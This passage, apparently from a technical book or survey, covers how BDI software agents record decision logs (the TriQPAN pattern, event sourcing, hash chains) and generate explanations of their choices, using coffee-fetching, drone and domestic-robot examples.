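The coffee agent's contract requires it to explain a run for up to 30 days afterward. By the time someone asks, Ann may be back in her office and the agent may have a different amount of money, so it can't work out its old reasons from the present situation. It needs a decision log, a stored record of what it did and what it considered.

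Running the agent again is a poor substitute for recording its decisions. Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker (2017), in *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs*, tested 42 multi-agent systems written by first-year students. They needed 11 runs on average to reproduce all of a system's known failures. A few systems took up to 300, and the average excludes some extreme cases that took more than 500.

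### Logging by hand

The simplest method is for the programmer to write a logging instruction next to every decision that may need explaining. Harbers, Van den Bosch and Meyer (2009), in *A Methodology for Developing Self-Explaining Agents for Virtual Training*, took this approach. Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Davey (2024), in *Design Patterns for Explainable Agents (XAg)*, show how it looks in 2APL, an agent programming language:

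```
Monitor <- true | [ adopt(Check(X)); UpdateLog(Check(X),t) ]
```

When the agent has the goal *Monitor*, it adopts the goal of checking *X* and then logs that it did so at time *t*. The square brackets mean that the agent must complete both steps without interruption. Without them, a firefighting agent could put out a fire, notice a victim and rush off before it updated the log. The missing entry is a worse problem if the agent also relies on the log for its own beliefs, because it might go back to fight a fire that is already out. If the agent instead wrote the entry first and was then interrupted, the log would contain an action that never happened.

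The entry contains a goal and a time, but not the agent's reason for adopting the goal or the alternatives it had. A programmer could log those too, since Harbers and colleagues leave the choice of what to log to whoever knows which explanations people will want. But the programmer has to remember to do it for every decision. Rodriguez and colleagues add that the method came with templates for some case studies but no general formalism.

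Another option is to put the logging in the interpreter, the software that runs the agent's program, rather than in the program itself. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2019) do this for the BDI language Gwendolen in *The “Why did you do that?” Button*. The interpreter adds a log entry whenever it creates an intention, finds that a plan's condition holds, selects a plan or performs an action. It also gives each intention an ID number, because a Gwendolen agent can switch between several intentions and nobody could otherwise tell which plan an action belonged to.

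This saves the programmer work, but the log can still leave out the reason for a choice. By default, Gwendolen picks the first applicable plan in the order the programmer wrote them. If a firefighting agent's plan for dealing with an explosion risk comes before its plan for rescuing a victim, and both apply, the agent deals with the explosion risk. Swapping the two plans would make it rescue the victim first. The log lists the same two applicable plans either way, and the priority that decided between them appears only in the order of the plans in the program.

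### The TriQPAN pattern

A design pattern is a reusable solution to a common design problem. Rodriguez and colleagues observed that an agent's decisions tend to go through the same steps, whether it is adopting a goal or choosing a plan. Their pattern, TriQPAN, takes its name from these steps:

1. Trigger: an event starts the decision. It may be something the agent perceives, a change in its beliefs or the adoption of a goal.
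2. Query: the agent looks up the information it needs, such as its current beliefs.
3. Process: it uses the trigger and the query results to choose what to do, if anything.
4. Action: it carries out the choice. This can be external, such as moving, or internal, such as updating a belief.
5. Notify: it announces every change of state that resulted. It then publishes a single event, called XAgentProcess, that describes the whole decision.

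The XAgentProcess event is what makes the decision explainable later. When the coffee agent chooses a plan, the event contains the following:

| Part of the event | Content for the choice of a coffee plan |
|---|---|
| Name and implementation | "PlanSelection", and the program class that ran |
| Trigger | The event that told the agent to review its plans |
| Queries | The goal that has no plan yet, and the candidate plans with their ratings |
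| Criteria | "highest applicability" |
| Actions | The agent attached the kitchen plan to the goal |

The event includes the options that the agent rejected, which Harbers and colleagues' log line omits. For the process step, the event includes only a name and a short description of the criterion.

The notification from one decision can trigger the next. For example, a request to consider a goal triggers the decision to adopt or abandon it. If the agent adopts the goal, the notification triggers the decision to activate it, and activation triggers the choice of a plan. Someone reading the log can follow this chain backwards from a plan to the original request.

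Rodriguez and colleagues built the pattern into the goal-reasoning engine of SARL, an agent programming language. A developer who uses the standard engine gets these events without writing any logging code. Developers can also apply the pattern to other kinds of agents, but they have to fill in the events themselves.

The waste-store rover's detour also fits the pattern. The obstacle is the trigger, the rule against collisions is the criterion, and the change of waypoint is the action. But the log includes the sensor reading only if the perception software publishes it, so the pattern has to cover that software too.

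### Two rules for a repeatable decision

The pattern has two important restrictions. The first is that a decision must not loop from action back to query. If the agent needs to respond to the result of its own action, it has to start a new decision, triggered by the notification of that action.

Suppose the coffee agent asks a colleague for a staff card, checks whether it now has one and then chooses where to go. If it did all this in one decision, the recorded event would mix beliefs from before and after the request, and a reader might not be able to tell which beliefs led to the choice. If the steps are split into two decisions, each event describes the agent's beliefs at one point in time.

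The second rule is that a decision must have no hidden state. It can depend only on the trigger and the results of the queries:

```
actions = f(trigger, query results)
```

The same inputs therefore always give the same actions. An agent that used a private counter to alternate between the kitchen and the office would break this rule, because two identical events could lead to different plans. The programmer can fix this by storing the counter as a belief and querying it, so that its value appears in the event. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that anyone can then rerun a decision from its event and check that they get the same result, which also helps test whether explanations are true.

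### Event sourcing

TriQPAN stores its events using event sourcing, an established technique in business software. *Event Sourcing* (Fowler, 2005) explains the technique with a program that tracks ships. An ordinary program stores each ship's current location and overwrites it when the ship moves. With event sourcing, the program stores each departure and arrival in order, and every change to a ship's location must come from one of these events. To find where a ship was on a past date, the program starts with an empty record and applies the events up to that date.

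Replaying a long history is slow, so programs often save a snapshot, for example every night, and replay only the events that came after it. Events also have to contain enough information to be reversed. "Add $10 to the account" can be reversed by subtracting $10, but "set the account to $110" can't be reversed unless the program also stored the old balance.

Fowler describes two complications with replaying events that involve outside systems, and both matter for robots. First, if the original program sent messages to other systems, a replay must not send them again. A replay of the rover's patrol, for example, should not start its motors. Second, outside information changes. If a program looked up an exchange rate on 5 December and somebody replays the event on 20 December, the replay needs the old rate. Unless the source can reliably supply past values, the program has to store every answer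 it receives. An agent has the same problem with sensors, because it can't go back and take a past reading again.

According to Fowler, some features that build on event sourcing are very hard to add to a system that wasn't designed for it, which is another reason to design the log early.

### The coffee agent's ratings

Rodriguez and colleagues used the coffee example to show what a stored decision looks like. Their agent rates each plan and chooses the one with the highest rating. It scores coffee quality as 0.3 for "BAD", 0.5 for "GOOD" and 1 for "VERY_GOOD". It scores cost as 1 for free coffee, 0.8 for a low price and 0.5 for a high price. It multiplies these scores by 1 if the plan's condition holds and by 0 if it doesn't.

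In the published run, a staff card was available and Ann was out:

```
kitchen = quality × cost × card available = 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.3
office  = quality × cost × Ann in office  = 0.5 × 1 × 0 = 0
```

The agent went to the kitchen. If Ann had been in, the office would have scored 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5, and the agent would have chosen it.

The log therefore contains enough to answer "why the kitchen rather than the office?" correctly. The agent would have preferred the office coffee, but the office was unavailable. The final ratings alone don't show this, because a zero could also mean that the agent had a very low opinion of the office coffee. The agent's contract requires it to distinguish these cases, so the log must record the separate factors as well as their product.

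The shop also scored 0, but the paper doesn't give its factors. If its coffee is very good and its price is high, it would score 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 whenever the agent could pay. That would beat the kitchen, so this agent would give quality more weight than the one in the contract example, which preferred free coffee. The shop would also tie with the office when Ann is in, and "highest applicability" would not explain how the agent broke the tie.

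The published log also includes a distance for each plan, 20 for the kitchen and 0 for the office, but the formula doesn't use it. An explanation component that treated every logged value as a reason could falsely report that distance influenced the choice. An agent needs to log the values it had and mark which of them it used.

### Asking the log questions

Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish three types of query:

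| Type | Example question | What the query does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Why did you get coffee from the kitchen?" | Finds the record of a particular decision or change |
| Temporal correlation | "Do you always get coffee within 10 minutes of starting work?" | Compares events over a period |
| Continuous | "Where are you going, and why?" | Keeps running and adds an answer as each new decision comes in |

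The events go into EventStoreDB, a database designed for event sourcing. To answer "why bad coffee?", a developer writes a short JavaScript query that finds the events in which the agent's belief about its coffee changed. Each event contains the new value and a trace of the goals and plans that caused the change. The query inserts both into a sentence explaining that the agent got bad coffee because it selected the kitchen plan to achieve its goal of getting coffee.

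If the user then asks why it selected the kitchen plan, the system lists the options with their ratings: 30% for the kitchen and 0% for the office and the shop. It gives the same list if the user asks why it didn't choose the office. Rodriguez and colleagues themselves call this answer obscure. A user might mistake the 30% for a probability. The log has the factors needed for a better answer, but turning them into natural explanations takes further work.

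Temporal queries can count events, list a sequence or check whether something always or never happens. When asked where it has been, the coffee agent replies that it started in the office and then moved to the kitchen. Many of these queries are about what the agent did rather than why, but the answers are still useful because people in Wachowiak and colleagues' survey often asked for such details. An answer containing "always" applies only to the period the log covers.

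Some reasons involve several decisions. The agent may have no money at noon because it bought coffee from the shop that morning. The noon event shows that it couldn't pay, but finding out why requires a query that connects that event to the morning purchase. Rodriguez and Thangarajah list finding such reasons as an open problem, since they may lie in long sequences of decisions that seem unrelated.

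SARL did not fully support all of the queries when the paper appeared. It could explain why the agent preferred one plan to another, but support for the same question about two goals, such as coffee and tea, was intended for later. It partly supported "Why not?" questions about goals. SARL provided the mechanism for queries that count events but left the rest to developers.

### A drone without goals

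The second example is a search-and-rescue drone that reacts to events without an explicit structure of goals and plans. When it detects an object, it decides whether to go and identify it or continue to its previous target. When its battery is low, it returns to base. A continuous query shows the operator each decision as it happens:

| Event | Destination | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Object at (92, 73) | (92, 73) | Identify the closest object first |
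| Object at (25, 47) | (25, 47) | Identify the closest object first |
| Object at (52, 27) | (25, 47) | Identify the closest object first |
| Object at (51, 13) | (25, 47) | Identify the closest object first |
| Battery low | (0, 0), the base | Recharge when the battery is low |
| Object at (60, 56) | (0, 0) | Returning to base has priority |

The third, fourth and last rows are especially useful because they cover moments when the drone didn't change course. A log of movements alone would omit these moments, so an operator couldn't find out why the drone ignored the object at (60, 56).

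The answers don't include the drone's position, so the operator can't check whether (25, 47) was closer than (52, 27). An investigator would need the stored query results to include that position.

### What the log costs

Rodriguez and colleagues evaluated TriQPAN only on the coffee agent and the drone. These examples show that the pattern works for two small systems, one with goals and one without. They did not measure how much the logging slows an agent down or how much storage it needs, or test whether people understand the answers. Their claim of little or no overhead refers to extra work for developers, which they didn't measure either.

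The best available figures on runtime overhead come from debugging research by Koeman and colleagues. They ran four agents that controlled players in *Unreal Tournament 3*, a fast-moving video game, and counted how many cycles of taking in information and deciding what to do the agents completed per minute.

| What the system logged | Cycles per minute, all four agents | Storage per agent per minute |
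|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,256 | None |
| Incoming events only | 3,266 | 2 MB |
| Events and changes to beliefs and goals | 2,974 | 4 MB |
| The same, plus locations in the source code | 2,937 | About 5 MB |
| Every state in full | 316 | About 390 MB |

Logging the changes and code locations slowed the agents by about 10%, while logging every state in full slowed them by about 90%. Koeman and colleagues also checked whether the lighter logging affected the agents' behaviour. In almost 23,000 runs of student programs in a simpler environment, the same failures occurred with and without it, and the number of runs needed to reproduce them did not differ significantly.

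These results suggest that a decision log adds an acceptable overhead, but they are only a rough guide to the overhead of TriQPAN. Koeman and colleagues' system did not store ratings or criteria, and it wrote to local files instead of an event database. A robot with a slower processor may also have less capacity to spare for logging.

A long deployment can require a lot of storage. At 5 MB a minute, an agent running continuously would produce about 7 GB a day and 216 GB in 30 days. The coffee agent would need far less because it makes only a few decisions per run, but a fleet of busy drones could need much more. arc42's *Event Sourcing* warns that storage and replay time grow without limit, and that updated software may be unable to read old events.

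Engineers can save space by deleting old events after taking a snapshot. The snapshot preserves the agent's beliefs at that point but not how it came to hold them, so engineers can no longer explain earlier decisions. It therefore makes sense to base the deletion date on the explainability requirement. Engineers might delete raw camera images sooner, provided nobody needs them to explain why the agent detected an obstacle that wasn't there.

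### Criteria that drift from the code

TriQPAN's most serious weakness is visible in two lines of the published code for choosing a plan:

```
xag.criteria.put("winner", "highest applicability")
val winner = applicableLst.maxBy[ap | ap.applicability]
```

The first line writes the reason for the choice into the log, and the second line chooses the plan. The reason is text that a developer typed, and nothing connects it to the second line. If somebody changes the second line to choose the cheapest plan and forgets to update the first, the log will still give "highest applicability" as the criterion, and every explanation that uses that criterion will be false.

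The drone's code has the same problem, and its developer also enters the action in the log separately. One line sets the drone's destination to the base, and another logs the base as the destination. A programmer who later sends the drone to the nearest charging point has to change both lines.

A wrong action in the log is easier to find than a wrong criterion, because someone can rerun the decision and compare the result with the logged action. Rerunning it won't reveal a wrong criterion, since the program never reads the criterion's text. This is also a problem for the scoresheet's reliability field, because part of the log is only a developer's description of the decision module.

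The risk is smaller inside SARL's engine, where a few specialists maintain the code and many applications share it. It is greater when application developers replace parts of the engine or write their own decisions, as they did for the drone.

The best fix is probably to define the criterion once and use that definition both to make the decision and to log it. For example, the agent could store its rating formula as data, calculate the ratings from it and copy it into the log. The published coffee log contains the formula, but the paper doesn't show the code that calculates the ratings, so it is unclear whether the agent uses the logged formula or a developer wrote the formula out twice.

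It would also help to log the program's version, because the XAgentProcess event names the class that made the decision, but a class can change while its name stays the same. An investigator who wants to know why the rover hit a drum has to replay the decision with the faulty code, because the corrected code might have avoided the drum. By contrast, Fowler notes that a business can fix a bug and then replay old events to get the correct balances.

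### Random and learned choices

Many agents break the rule against hidden state by making random choices. If the office and the shop both score 0.5, the coffee agent might pick between them at random, so two events could be identical apart from the action. The simplest solution is to treat the random number as a query result and store it. The decision is then repeatable, and the agent can truthfully answer that the two plans scored equally and it picked one at random.

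A log can't always capture every random choice. Koeman and colleagues point out that some happen in the underlying system that stores and searches the agent's knowledge, where the agent language can't access them. The order in which several agents take their turns can also vary between runs. Koeman and colleagues therefore stored changes to beliefs and goals as well as incoming events. Their log can be used to reconstruct what the agent believed at any moment without rerunning the agent, although it may not show why the agent made a random choice.

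Learning causes a similar problem. Suppose the coffee agent lowers its score for kitchen coffee from 0.3 to 0.2 after complaints. An event containing only "BAD" and "free" would no longer be enough to reproduce an old rating. The published log avoids this by including the scores, which is easy with only six.

A neural network may have millions of learned values, so it's more practical to store a version number, keep a copy of every version and log each input. If another company runs the agent's language model, the developer may not be able to keep a copy, but the agent can store the model's response, as with the exchange rate in Fowler's example. This preserves what the agent acted on, but the reason in the log will be something like "the model gave this option the highest score", which doesn't explain much.

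### What the logged values mean

A complete log can still be hard to interpret. Rodriguez and Thangarajah give the example of a temperature recorded without its unit (Celsius or Fahrenheit). Categories such as "HIGH" and "LOW" are also unclear if nobody has recorded the threshold between them.

Rodriguez (2024), in *Agile Approach for Agent Oriented Software Engineering*, shows log entries from a simulation of residents evacuating during a natural disaster. Resident 8344 sees embers at 11:55:30 and then "believes anxietyFromSituation=0.3". Without the scale, a reader can't tell whether the resident is calm or close to panic. Each complete line also starts with 42930, the time in seconds since midnight. Later entries show that "do nothing" and a plan for residents with dependents nearby are both applicable, but a reader who doesn't know how the simulation uses anxiety would struggle to say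 what role it played.

The coffee log has a similar gap, since it records the distance to the kitchen as 20 without a unit. The original developer can probably remember these details, but an accident investigator two years later won't know them. Engineers can reduce the problem by storing units, scales and category boundaries in a data dictionary and recording the dictionary's version number with each event. The dictionary has to be versioned because someone may later change the threshold for "LOW" battery from 20% to 25%.

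Rodriguez and Thangarajah call for a standard format for events, including how agents should describe their criteria. hmteams' public repository, *Explainable Agent Patterns (XAG)*, provides sample event streams and is open to contributed patterns. A shared format would make it easier to build tools for several agent languages, but it wouldn't define what a value such as an anxiety of 0.3 means in a particular simulation.

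### Protecting the log from tampering

Someone may want to alter a log that could be used to decide who pays for an accident. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest using their events for auditing but don't discuss tampering. In event sourcing, as arc42 describes it, events never change, and corrections are appended as new events. This convention wouldn't stop a database administrator from editing an entry directly.

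A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short code, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different code. Each new event *eₙ* gets a hash *hₙ* that also depends on the hash before it:

```
hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)
```

If someone changes an old event, its hash no longer matches, and neither do any of the later ones. A person with full control of the log could recalculate them all, so the operator should regularly send the latest hash to someone independent, such as an insurer or a regulator. Anyone can then check the log against that hash. Changes to events recorded after the last hash was sent could still go unnoticed, so the operator should send hashes often if the system could have serious accidents.

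A hash chain protects only what the agent wrote. If the criterion was already out of date when the agent logged it, the chain will preserve the wrong reason. The operator also has to make sure the agent can't skip entries, for example when its disk is full or its connection to the event database has failed.

Tamper protection can also conflict with privacy. The coffee agent's log records when Ann was in her office. If her employer agrees to delete these records, doing so would break the chain. The employer could avoid this by keeping Ann's details in a separate store and putting only a random reference number in the log. It could then delete the details without breaking the chain, but the agent could no longer explain that it went to the kitchen because it believed she was out.

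## Generating answers from an agent's goals, plans and beliefs

A decision log usually contains far more than people want to know, so a program answering a question has to pick out the few relevant entries and put them into words. For BDI agents, the goal-plan tree makes this fairly mechanical because it shows where the agent had to choose and what else it could have done.

### Collecting the reasons for an action

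Winikoff and colleagues' method takes three inputs: the tree, the sequence of actions the agent carried out, and a question of the form "why did you do *X*?", where *X* is an action. It returns a set of explanatory factors, mostly desires, beliefs and valuings. If *X* isn't in the sequence, the answer is "I didn't".

"Why did you get bad coffee?" asks about a result, so somebody first has to translate it into a question about the action that produced the result, which was getting coffee in the kitchen. Suppose the agent had its own staff card and some money, a colleague could also have lent it a card, and Ann was out. The agent got its card, went to the kitchen and got coffee. In his paper on contrastive explanations, Winikoff restates the method as a compact set of rules. Applied to this run, they give five factors:

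| Type of factor | Where the method looks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | Goals above the action in the tree, except those that require a choice between options | The agent wanted kitchen coffee |
| Belief | Preconditions of this action and all earlier ones | It had its own card |
| Belief | Conditions on the path down to the action | A staff card was available |
| Belief | Other options on that path whose conditions were false | Ann was not in her office |
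| Valuing | Other options on that path that were available | It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee |

The rules leave out the top goal, getting coffee, because "I wanted kitchen coffee" is more specific. That answer works well for a question such as "why did you get your card?", but here it nearly repeats the question.

The method also removes a precondition if an earlier action in the same sequence achieved it. For example, getting coffee in the kitchen requires the agent to be there with a card, but neither fact is in the table. The agent was in the kitchen because it had just gone there, so mentioning its location would add nothing.

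The original method searches down from the top goal through every branch in which the agent did something before the action in question. This includes the staff-card branch, so the method would apparently add a sixth factor, that the agent preferred its own card to a colleague's. The restated rules cover only choices directly above the action, so they leave this factor out. The shorter list seems better for someone complaining about the coffee.

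The explanation also depends on the type of goal. If the agent considers its options in a fixed order (a *sone* goal), the explanation includes only the earlier options whose conditions were false. If the options are mutually exclusive (*xone*), it includes none of the others, because the condition of the chosen option already rules them out. Neither type of goal produces valuings.

The 2021 method adds two kinds of factor. One is a link to a later action, so the answer to "why did you go to the kitchen?" can be that the agent had to be there to get coffee. Two actions are linked if the first achieves something the second needs and the second can happen only after the first. The other kind of factor is a failed attempt. Suppose the agent sets off for Ann's office to get coffee, finds that she has left for a meeting and goes to the shop instead. The method leaves out the failed branch when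 it collects the usual factors, then adds that the agent tried to get office coffee and failed.

### From factors to sentences

An agent that says only "I preferred kitchen coffee" doesn't explain much about its choice. Winikoff and colleagues therefore label each option with its coffee quality, cost and distance, and specify how important each attribute is to the agent. If quality matters most but other attributes can outweigh it, their program can explain that the agent accepted worse coffee because the kitchen was cheaper and closer than the shop, which is probably what the person wanted to know.

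The program fills in fixed sentence patterns, and its answers are a little awkward. One includes "I needed to pay shop in order to getCoffee shop". The coffee agent's contract forbids plan identifiers, so an answer containing "getKitchenCoffee" would break this rule, but engineers could fix that by giving each plan a plain English name. Otherwise, the method meets the contract's rule on content.

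A more serious problem is that Winikoff's compact rules treat any available option the agent didn't take as less preferred than the one it took. If the coffee agent picked between two equal options at random, the explanation would still falsely include a preference. The program therefore needs to check the log for the basis of the choice before it reports a valuing.

### Contrastive questions

Winikoff answers "why *X* rather than *F*?" by treating the foil *F* as a filter on the full explanation:

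- The filter removes goals and conditions that lie above both *X* and *F* in the tree, since they would have led to either.
- It keeps the preconditions of *X* but removes those of earlier actions. The assumption is that the questioner would have asked about an earlier action if it had been surprising.
- It keeps the reasons for the choice at the lowest goal above both *X* and *F*, because that is where the agent could have gone either way.

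In Winikoff's example, the full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six factors. If the question is "why did you get your own card rather than a colleague's?", only two remain: the agent had its own card, and it preferred to use it.

The filter is less helpful for "why the kitchen rather than the shop?", which the contract also requires the agent to answer. Winikoff's test for a valid foil requires both *X* and *F* to be possible first actions of their options, so the question becomes why the agent got its own card rather than going to the shop. Applying the published rules to this question leaves all six factors in place, including Ann's absence and the preference for the agent's own card, which have nothing to do with the shop. These two factors remain because the rules don't include a check for whether each rejected option is the one that contains the foil. Adding that check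 would be a sensible improvement.

Contrastive filtering can shorten explanations much more in bigger trees. Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each and compared full and contrastive explanations. Once the full explanation had more than about 10 factors, the median contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length however long the full one became. This comparison measures the number of factors, so it doesn't show whether the filter kept the useful ones.

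When the questioner doesn't state a foil, the program calculates the answer for every valid foil and combines the answers. This avoids guessing, but it can bring back much of the length that using a single foil removes. A wrong guess can be worse than a long answer. In one of Winikoff's scenarios, a robot flips a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation used throwing the pancake as the foil. The explanation therefore omitted that the pancake was ready to flip, so someone who wondered why the robot flipped it at that moment would not have got an answer.

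Davies and Esfandiari look for the point at which the foil stopped being possible, and return the smallest set of logged events that shows it. If Ann was in when the agent started but she left later, her departure would explain why the agent didn't use the office. The shop was available throughout, so the answer about the shop has to come from a preference.

### AgentSpeaX

A goal-plan tree has one node per step, but a real agent may repeat the same step many times under different circumstances. *AgentSpeaX* (Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, 2026) therefore attaches times to the factors, and defines them for programs written in AgentSpeak. It assumes a trace of the agent's beliefs at each moment, the plans it adopted with their variables filled in, and every step it carried out. A step can be an action, a belief update, a check of a belief or the adoption of a sub-goal.

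Their rules determine when something counts as a reason for step *x*:

| Factor | Rule |
|---|---|
| Desire | *x* was part of a plan that the agent adopted to pursue this goal |
| Belief about a precondition | The agent believed it when it carried out *x*, and earlier steps had not already guaranteed it |
| Belief about the chosen plan | The plan's context condition held when the agent selected it |
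| Belief about a rejected plan | The plan had the same trigger, but its context condition did not hold |
| Valuing | The rejected plan was also applicable, and the agent preferred the chosen one |

The last rule can be written out as follows, with the assumptions above the line and the conclusion below it:

```
x belongs to plan P2, directly or through a sub-goal
P1 and P2 have the same trigger
the context conditions of P1 and P2 both held at time t
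the agent preferred P2 to P1 at time t
-------------------------------------------------------
V:(P1 < P2, t) is a reason for x
```

The fourth assumption fixes the problem with random choices. The rule produces a valuing only if the agent had a preference and the trace contains evidence of it.

AgentSpeaX also adds two message types to KQML, a language agents use to communicate. An AskWhy message contains the step, its time and an optional foil. The receiving agent replies with a TellWhy message containing the set of factors, which is empty if the step didn't happen at that time. The asking agent suspends the intention behind its question until the reply arrives, as it would for other kinds of question.

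The AgentSpeaX paper demonstrates the rules on a cleaning robot that checks one location after another. At time 1 there is no garbage and the robot moves on; at time 2 it finds some and picks it up. When asked why, the program returns both "garbage" and "not garbage" as beliefs, which would contradict each other without the times. The published excerpt of the answer has eight factors. Five are labelled desires but have names such as "ensure_pick_rec", and two express the same fact, that there was garbage at time 2. The answer is useful to a programmer, but anyone else would need a shorter version.

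Winikoff and colleagues argue that their assumptions can lead to missing detail or unnecessary factors but never to incorrect ones. They present this as a property of the rules and don't prove it formally. The claim also depends on the trace being accurate, including any preferences a programmer entered by hand.

What the rules leave out is important in practice:

- They don't yet fully cover plans triggered by changes in belief, because that requires linking the change to whatever caused it. Many reactive agents depend on such plans.
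- They use preconditions and effects only if somebody has made them explicit, which ordinary AgentSpeak programs often don't do.
- They trace only simple inferences between beliefs. If the agent reached a belief through a recursive rule, the explanation can't show how.
- They don't handle actions with random outcomes.

Jason, the AgentSpeak-based language for which the paper adapts the rules, poses a further difficulty. Like Gwendolen, Jason takes the first applicable plan in the program. AgentSpeaX reports the earlier plans that were unavailable, and it reports a preference only if somebody has supplied extra information. If the kitchen plan comes first in the program and the agent is asked why it chose the kitchen, it could answer that a staff card was available, but it would not mention the shop or the order of the plans. This answer is safe but incomplete, and the coffee contract would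 require the agent to admit that it can't say more.

The explainer has been implemented in Prolog, and separate software can extract traces from Jason. When the paper appeared, no software converted these traces into input for the explainer, so the robot's trace was translated by hand. The system's performance on a long run has not yet been shown.

### Finding the disagreement through dialogue

All these methods assume that the questioner mainly lacks information about the agent's reasons, but people may also be wrong about what plans the agent has or what it saw. Winikoff and colleagues describe an earlier dialogue-based approach in which two parties with different views of a run gradually reveal those views to each other, so the explanation focuses on the user's concerns.

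Suppose a colleague expected the agent to get coffee from Ann's office and asks why it didn't. The agent can ask why it should have gone there. The colleague points to the plan for getting coffee from Ann's office, which applies when she is in. The agent replies that it had believed she was out since 9:40. When the colleague asks why, the agent cites a sensor reading that her door was closed. The colleague had seen Ann at her desk, so they have found that they disagree about whether she was in. The agent's choice followed from its beliefs, and the fault lies in how it decides whether someone is in.

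The dialogue could instead have shown that the colleague had assumed a plan the agent doesn't have, or thought that the office plan had priority over the kitchen plan. If both sides apply the rules for choosing plans correctly, a disagreement about an action must come from a difference in plans, priorities, starting beliefs or observations. The dialogue must also end eventually, because explaining a belief means going back to an earlier event and every run has a beginning.

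A dialogue can reveal a misunderstanding that a contrastive answer would leave in place. However, it takes more effort, and a person may forget a condition or apply a rule wrongly. An agent that goes through every belief behind every plan would also be tedious to talk to. It helps if each side asks "why?" only about points it disagrees with.

### Explanations at several levels

Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents*, propose generating explanations at three levels from the execution logs of Jason agents. Their example is a domestic robot that fetches beer but has to respect a daily limit. Once the owner has reached the limit, the robot refuses. The three levels explain the refusal differently:

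| Level | Intended reader | Explanation of the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | End user | The daily limit did not allow another beer |
| Design | Software designer | The agent was handling the failure of the goal that the owner should have a beer |
| Implementation | Developer | The agent had created the goal "has(owner,beer)" |

Yan and colleagues first turn the log into a narrative, a list of events described in English. The reader picks an event and asks why it happened, and the answer consists of other events at the same level of detail. Each level therefore needs a set of events and a function that finds the explanation for an event. Every level above the lowest also needs a function that links each event to the more detailed events it came from.

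That link matters because a technically correct log entry can mislead. In the last line of the developer's narrative of the refusal, the robot removes the goal "has(owner,beer)" because it has achieved it. The owner had no beer, but Jason apparently treated the goal as achieved because the plan for refusing had run successfully. Translating each line directly into plain English would therefore give the owner false information. The design-level narrative correctly describes the robot as unable to accomplish the goal.

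Yan and colleagues also require the levels to agree. If event *A* explains event *B* at the design level, then the detailed events behind *A* should explain those behind *B*. This rule is sensible, but their own explanation functions don't seem to satisfy it. At the design level, the actions that the agent carried out explain why it accomplished an intention. At the implementation level, the function always returns the creation of a goal instead. They describe the implementation-level function as a simple example that needs improvement.

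This simplicity also limits the answers. If asked why it got a beer from the fridge, the robot would reply that its goal was to give its owner a beer. It would not mention that beer was available or that the owner was still under the limit, even though the plan depended on both. The narrative for developers lists the plan options, so a better function could use them.

The prototype covers only the design and implementation levels. The domain level needs knowledge that isn't in the agent's program, such as which combination of events counts as "the robot checked the daily limit". Yan and colleagues suggest taking this knowledge from the use cases that engineers write when they specify the system. The coffee agent's contract requires explanations for staff who have never seen the program, so the agent's engineers would themselves have to write a description for each outcome that staff care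 about.

### Letting a language model write the answer

Fixed sentence patterns are predictable but stiff, and someone has to write one for every kind of answer. A language model could turn the same factors into natural English, adjust the wording for different readers and link "why is this coffee so awful?" to the kitchen plan. Winikoff and colleagues plan to connect AgentSpeaX to ChatBDI, a system that uses language models to let people talk to BDI agents, so that ChatBDI can phrase the reasons AgentSpeaX supplies.

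A language model that rewords an explanation can change the reasons in it. Given the five factors behind the bad coffee, it might add that the agent was in a hurry, which sounds plausible but isn't one of them. It might also leave out "I did not believe that Ann was in", and the reader could then conclude that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to office coffee. A subtler error would be to change that factor to "Ann was out". AgentSpeak agents treat a missing belief as false when they check a condition, so the agent may have had no information about Ann at all.

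Leaving out some reasons can be acceptable, because the contract allows only two sentences and five factors may not fit. But a rule, such as Winikoff's filter, should determine what to omit before the language model sees the factors. Otherwise, the model could drop the decisive reason because the sentence reads better without it. Omitting too much is also a mistake, since Winikoff and Sidorenko found evidence in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* that explanations with a single factor are too short.

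Recent evidence from automated driving is encouraging but not conclusive. Gyevnar, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built AXIS, in which a language model queries a driving simulator before it writes an explanation. The queries can test what would happen under different conditions or if something were removed from the scene. Across ten scenarios and five language models, AXIS improved the perceived correctness of explanations by at least 7.7% over the baselines. For four of the models, it also improved the accuracy of predictions about a vehicle's goals by 23%.

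These results suggest that a language model explains behaviour better when it can investigate it. However, another language model evaluated the explanations, and the evaluation measured perceived correctness rather than how many reasons were added or dropped. The driving agents also had no list of BDI factors to compare the text with. User studies of BDI explanations don't supply this evidence either. In Winikoff's study of contrastive explanations, for example, software selected the reasons but a person put them into English.

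With BDI agents, engineers can at least define the errors precisely. If *R* is the set of reasons given to the language model and *A* is the set expressed in its answer, then:

```
added reasons   = A − R
dropped reasons = R − A
```

Both sets should be empty. The hard part is finding *A*, because it requires identifying the reasons in the sentence. A second language model could do this, but it might overlook the same error. Engineers could make this easier by using a fixed phrase for each factor and letting the language model write only the text in between, although the model could still add a false reason there.

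The coffee agent doesn't need to take this risk during a conversation. Its contract covers only 46 combinations of situation and question, so a language model could draft all the answers in advance and a person could check them. The agent would then look up the approved answer that matches its logged reasons. An agent with hundreds of plans would have too many combinations for this, so its engineers would have to choose between stiff sentences and a check that can miss errors.

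## Explaining agents whose decision process cannot be read

Suppose the coffee agent's developer replaces its plans with a neural network that has learned by trial and error where to get coffee. The agent still goes to the kitchen, Ann's office or the shop, but its program no longer contains plans, conditions or ratings that an explanation could cite. Such an agent is opaque, because nobody can find its reasons by reading its program. An agent that uses a language model to choose its next action is also opaque.

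Engineers can still look for patterns in what an opaque agent does over many runs, and rerun it in a simulator to see what changes its behaviour. If the agent is a language model, they can also read the reasons it writes down. This evidence is all indirect, so they need to know how far to rely on it.

### Counting what the agent does

A policy graph summarises an agent's behaviour as a network of situations and the moves between them. *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) builds one from observation alone and uses it to infer what the agent is trying to achieve.

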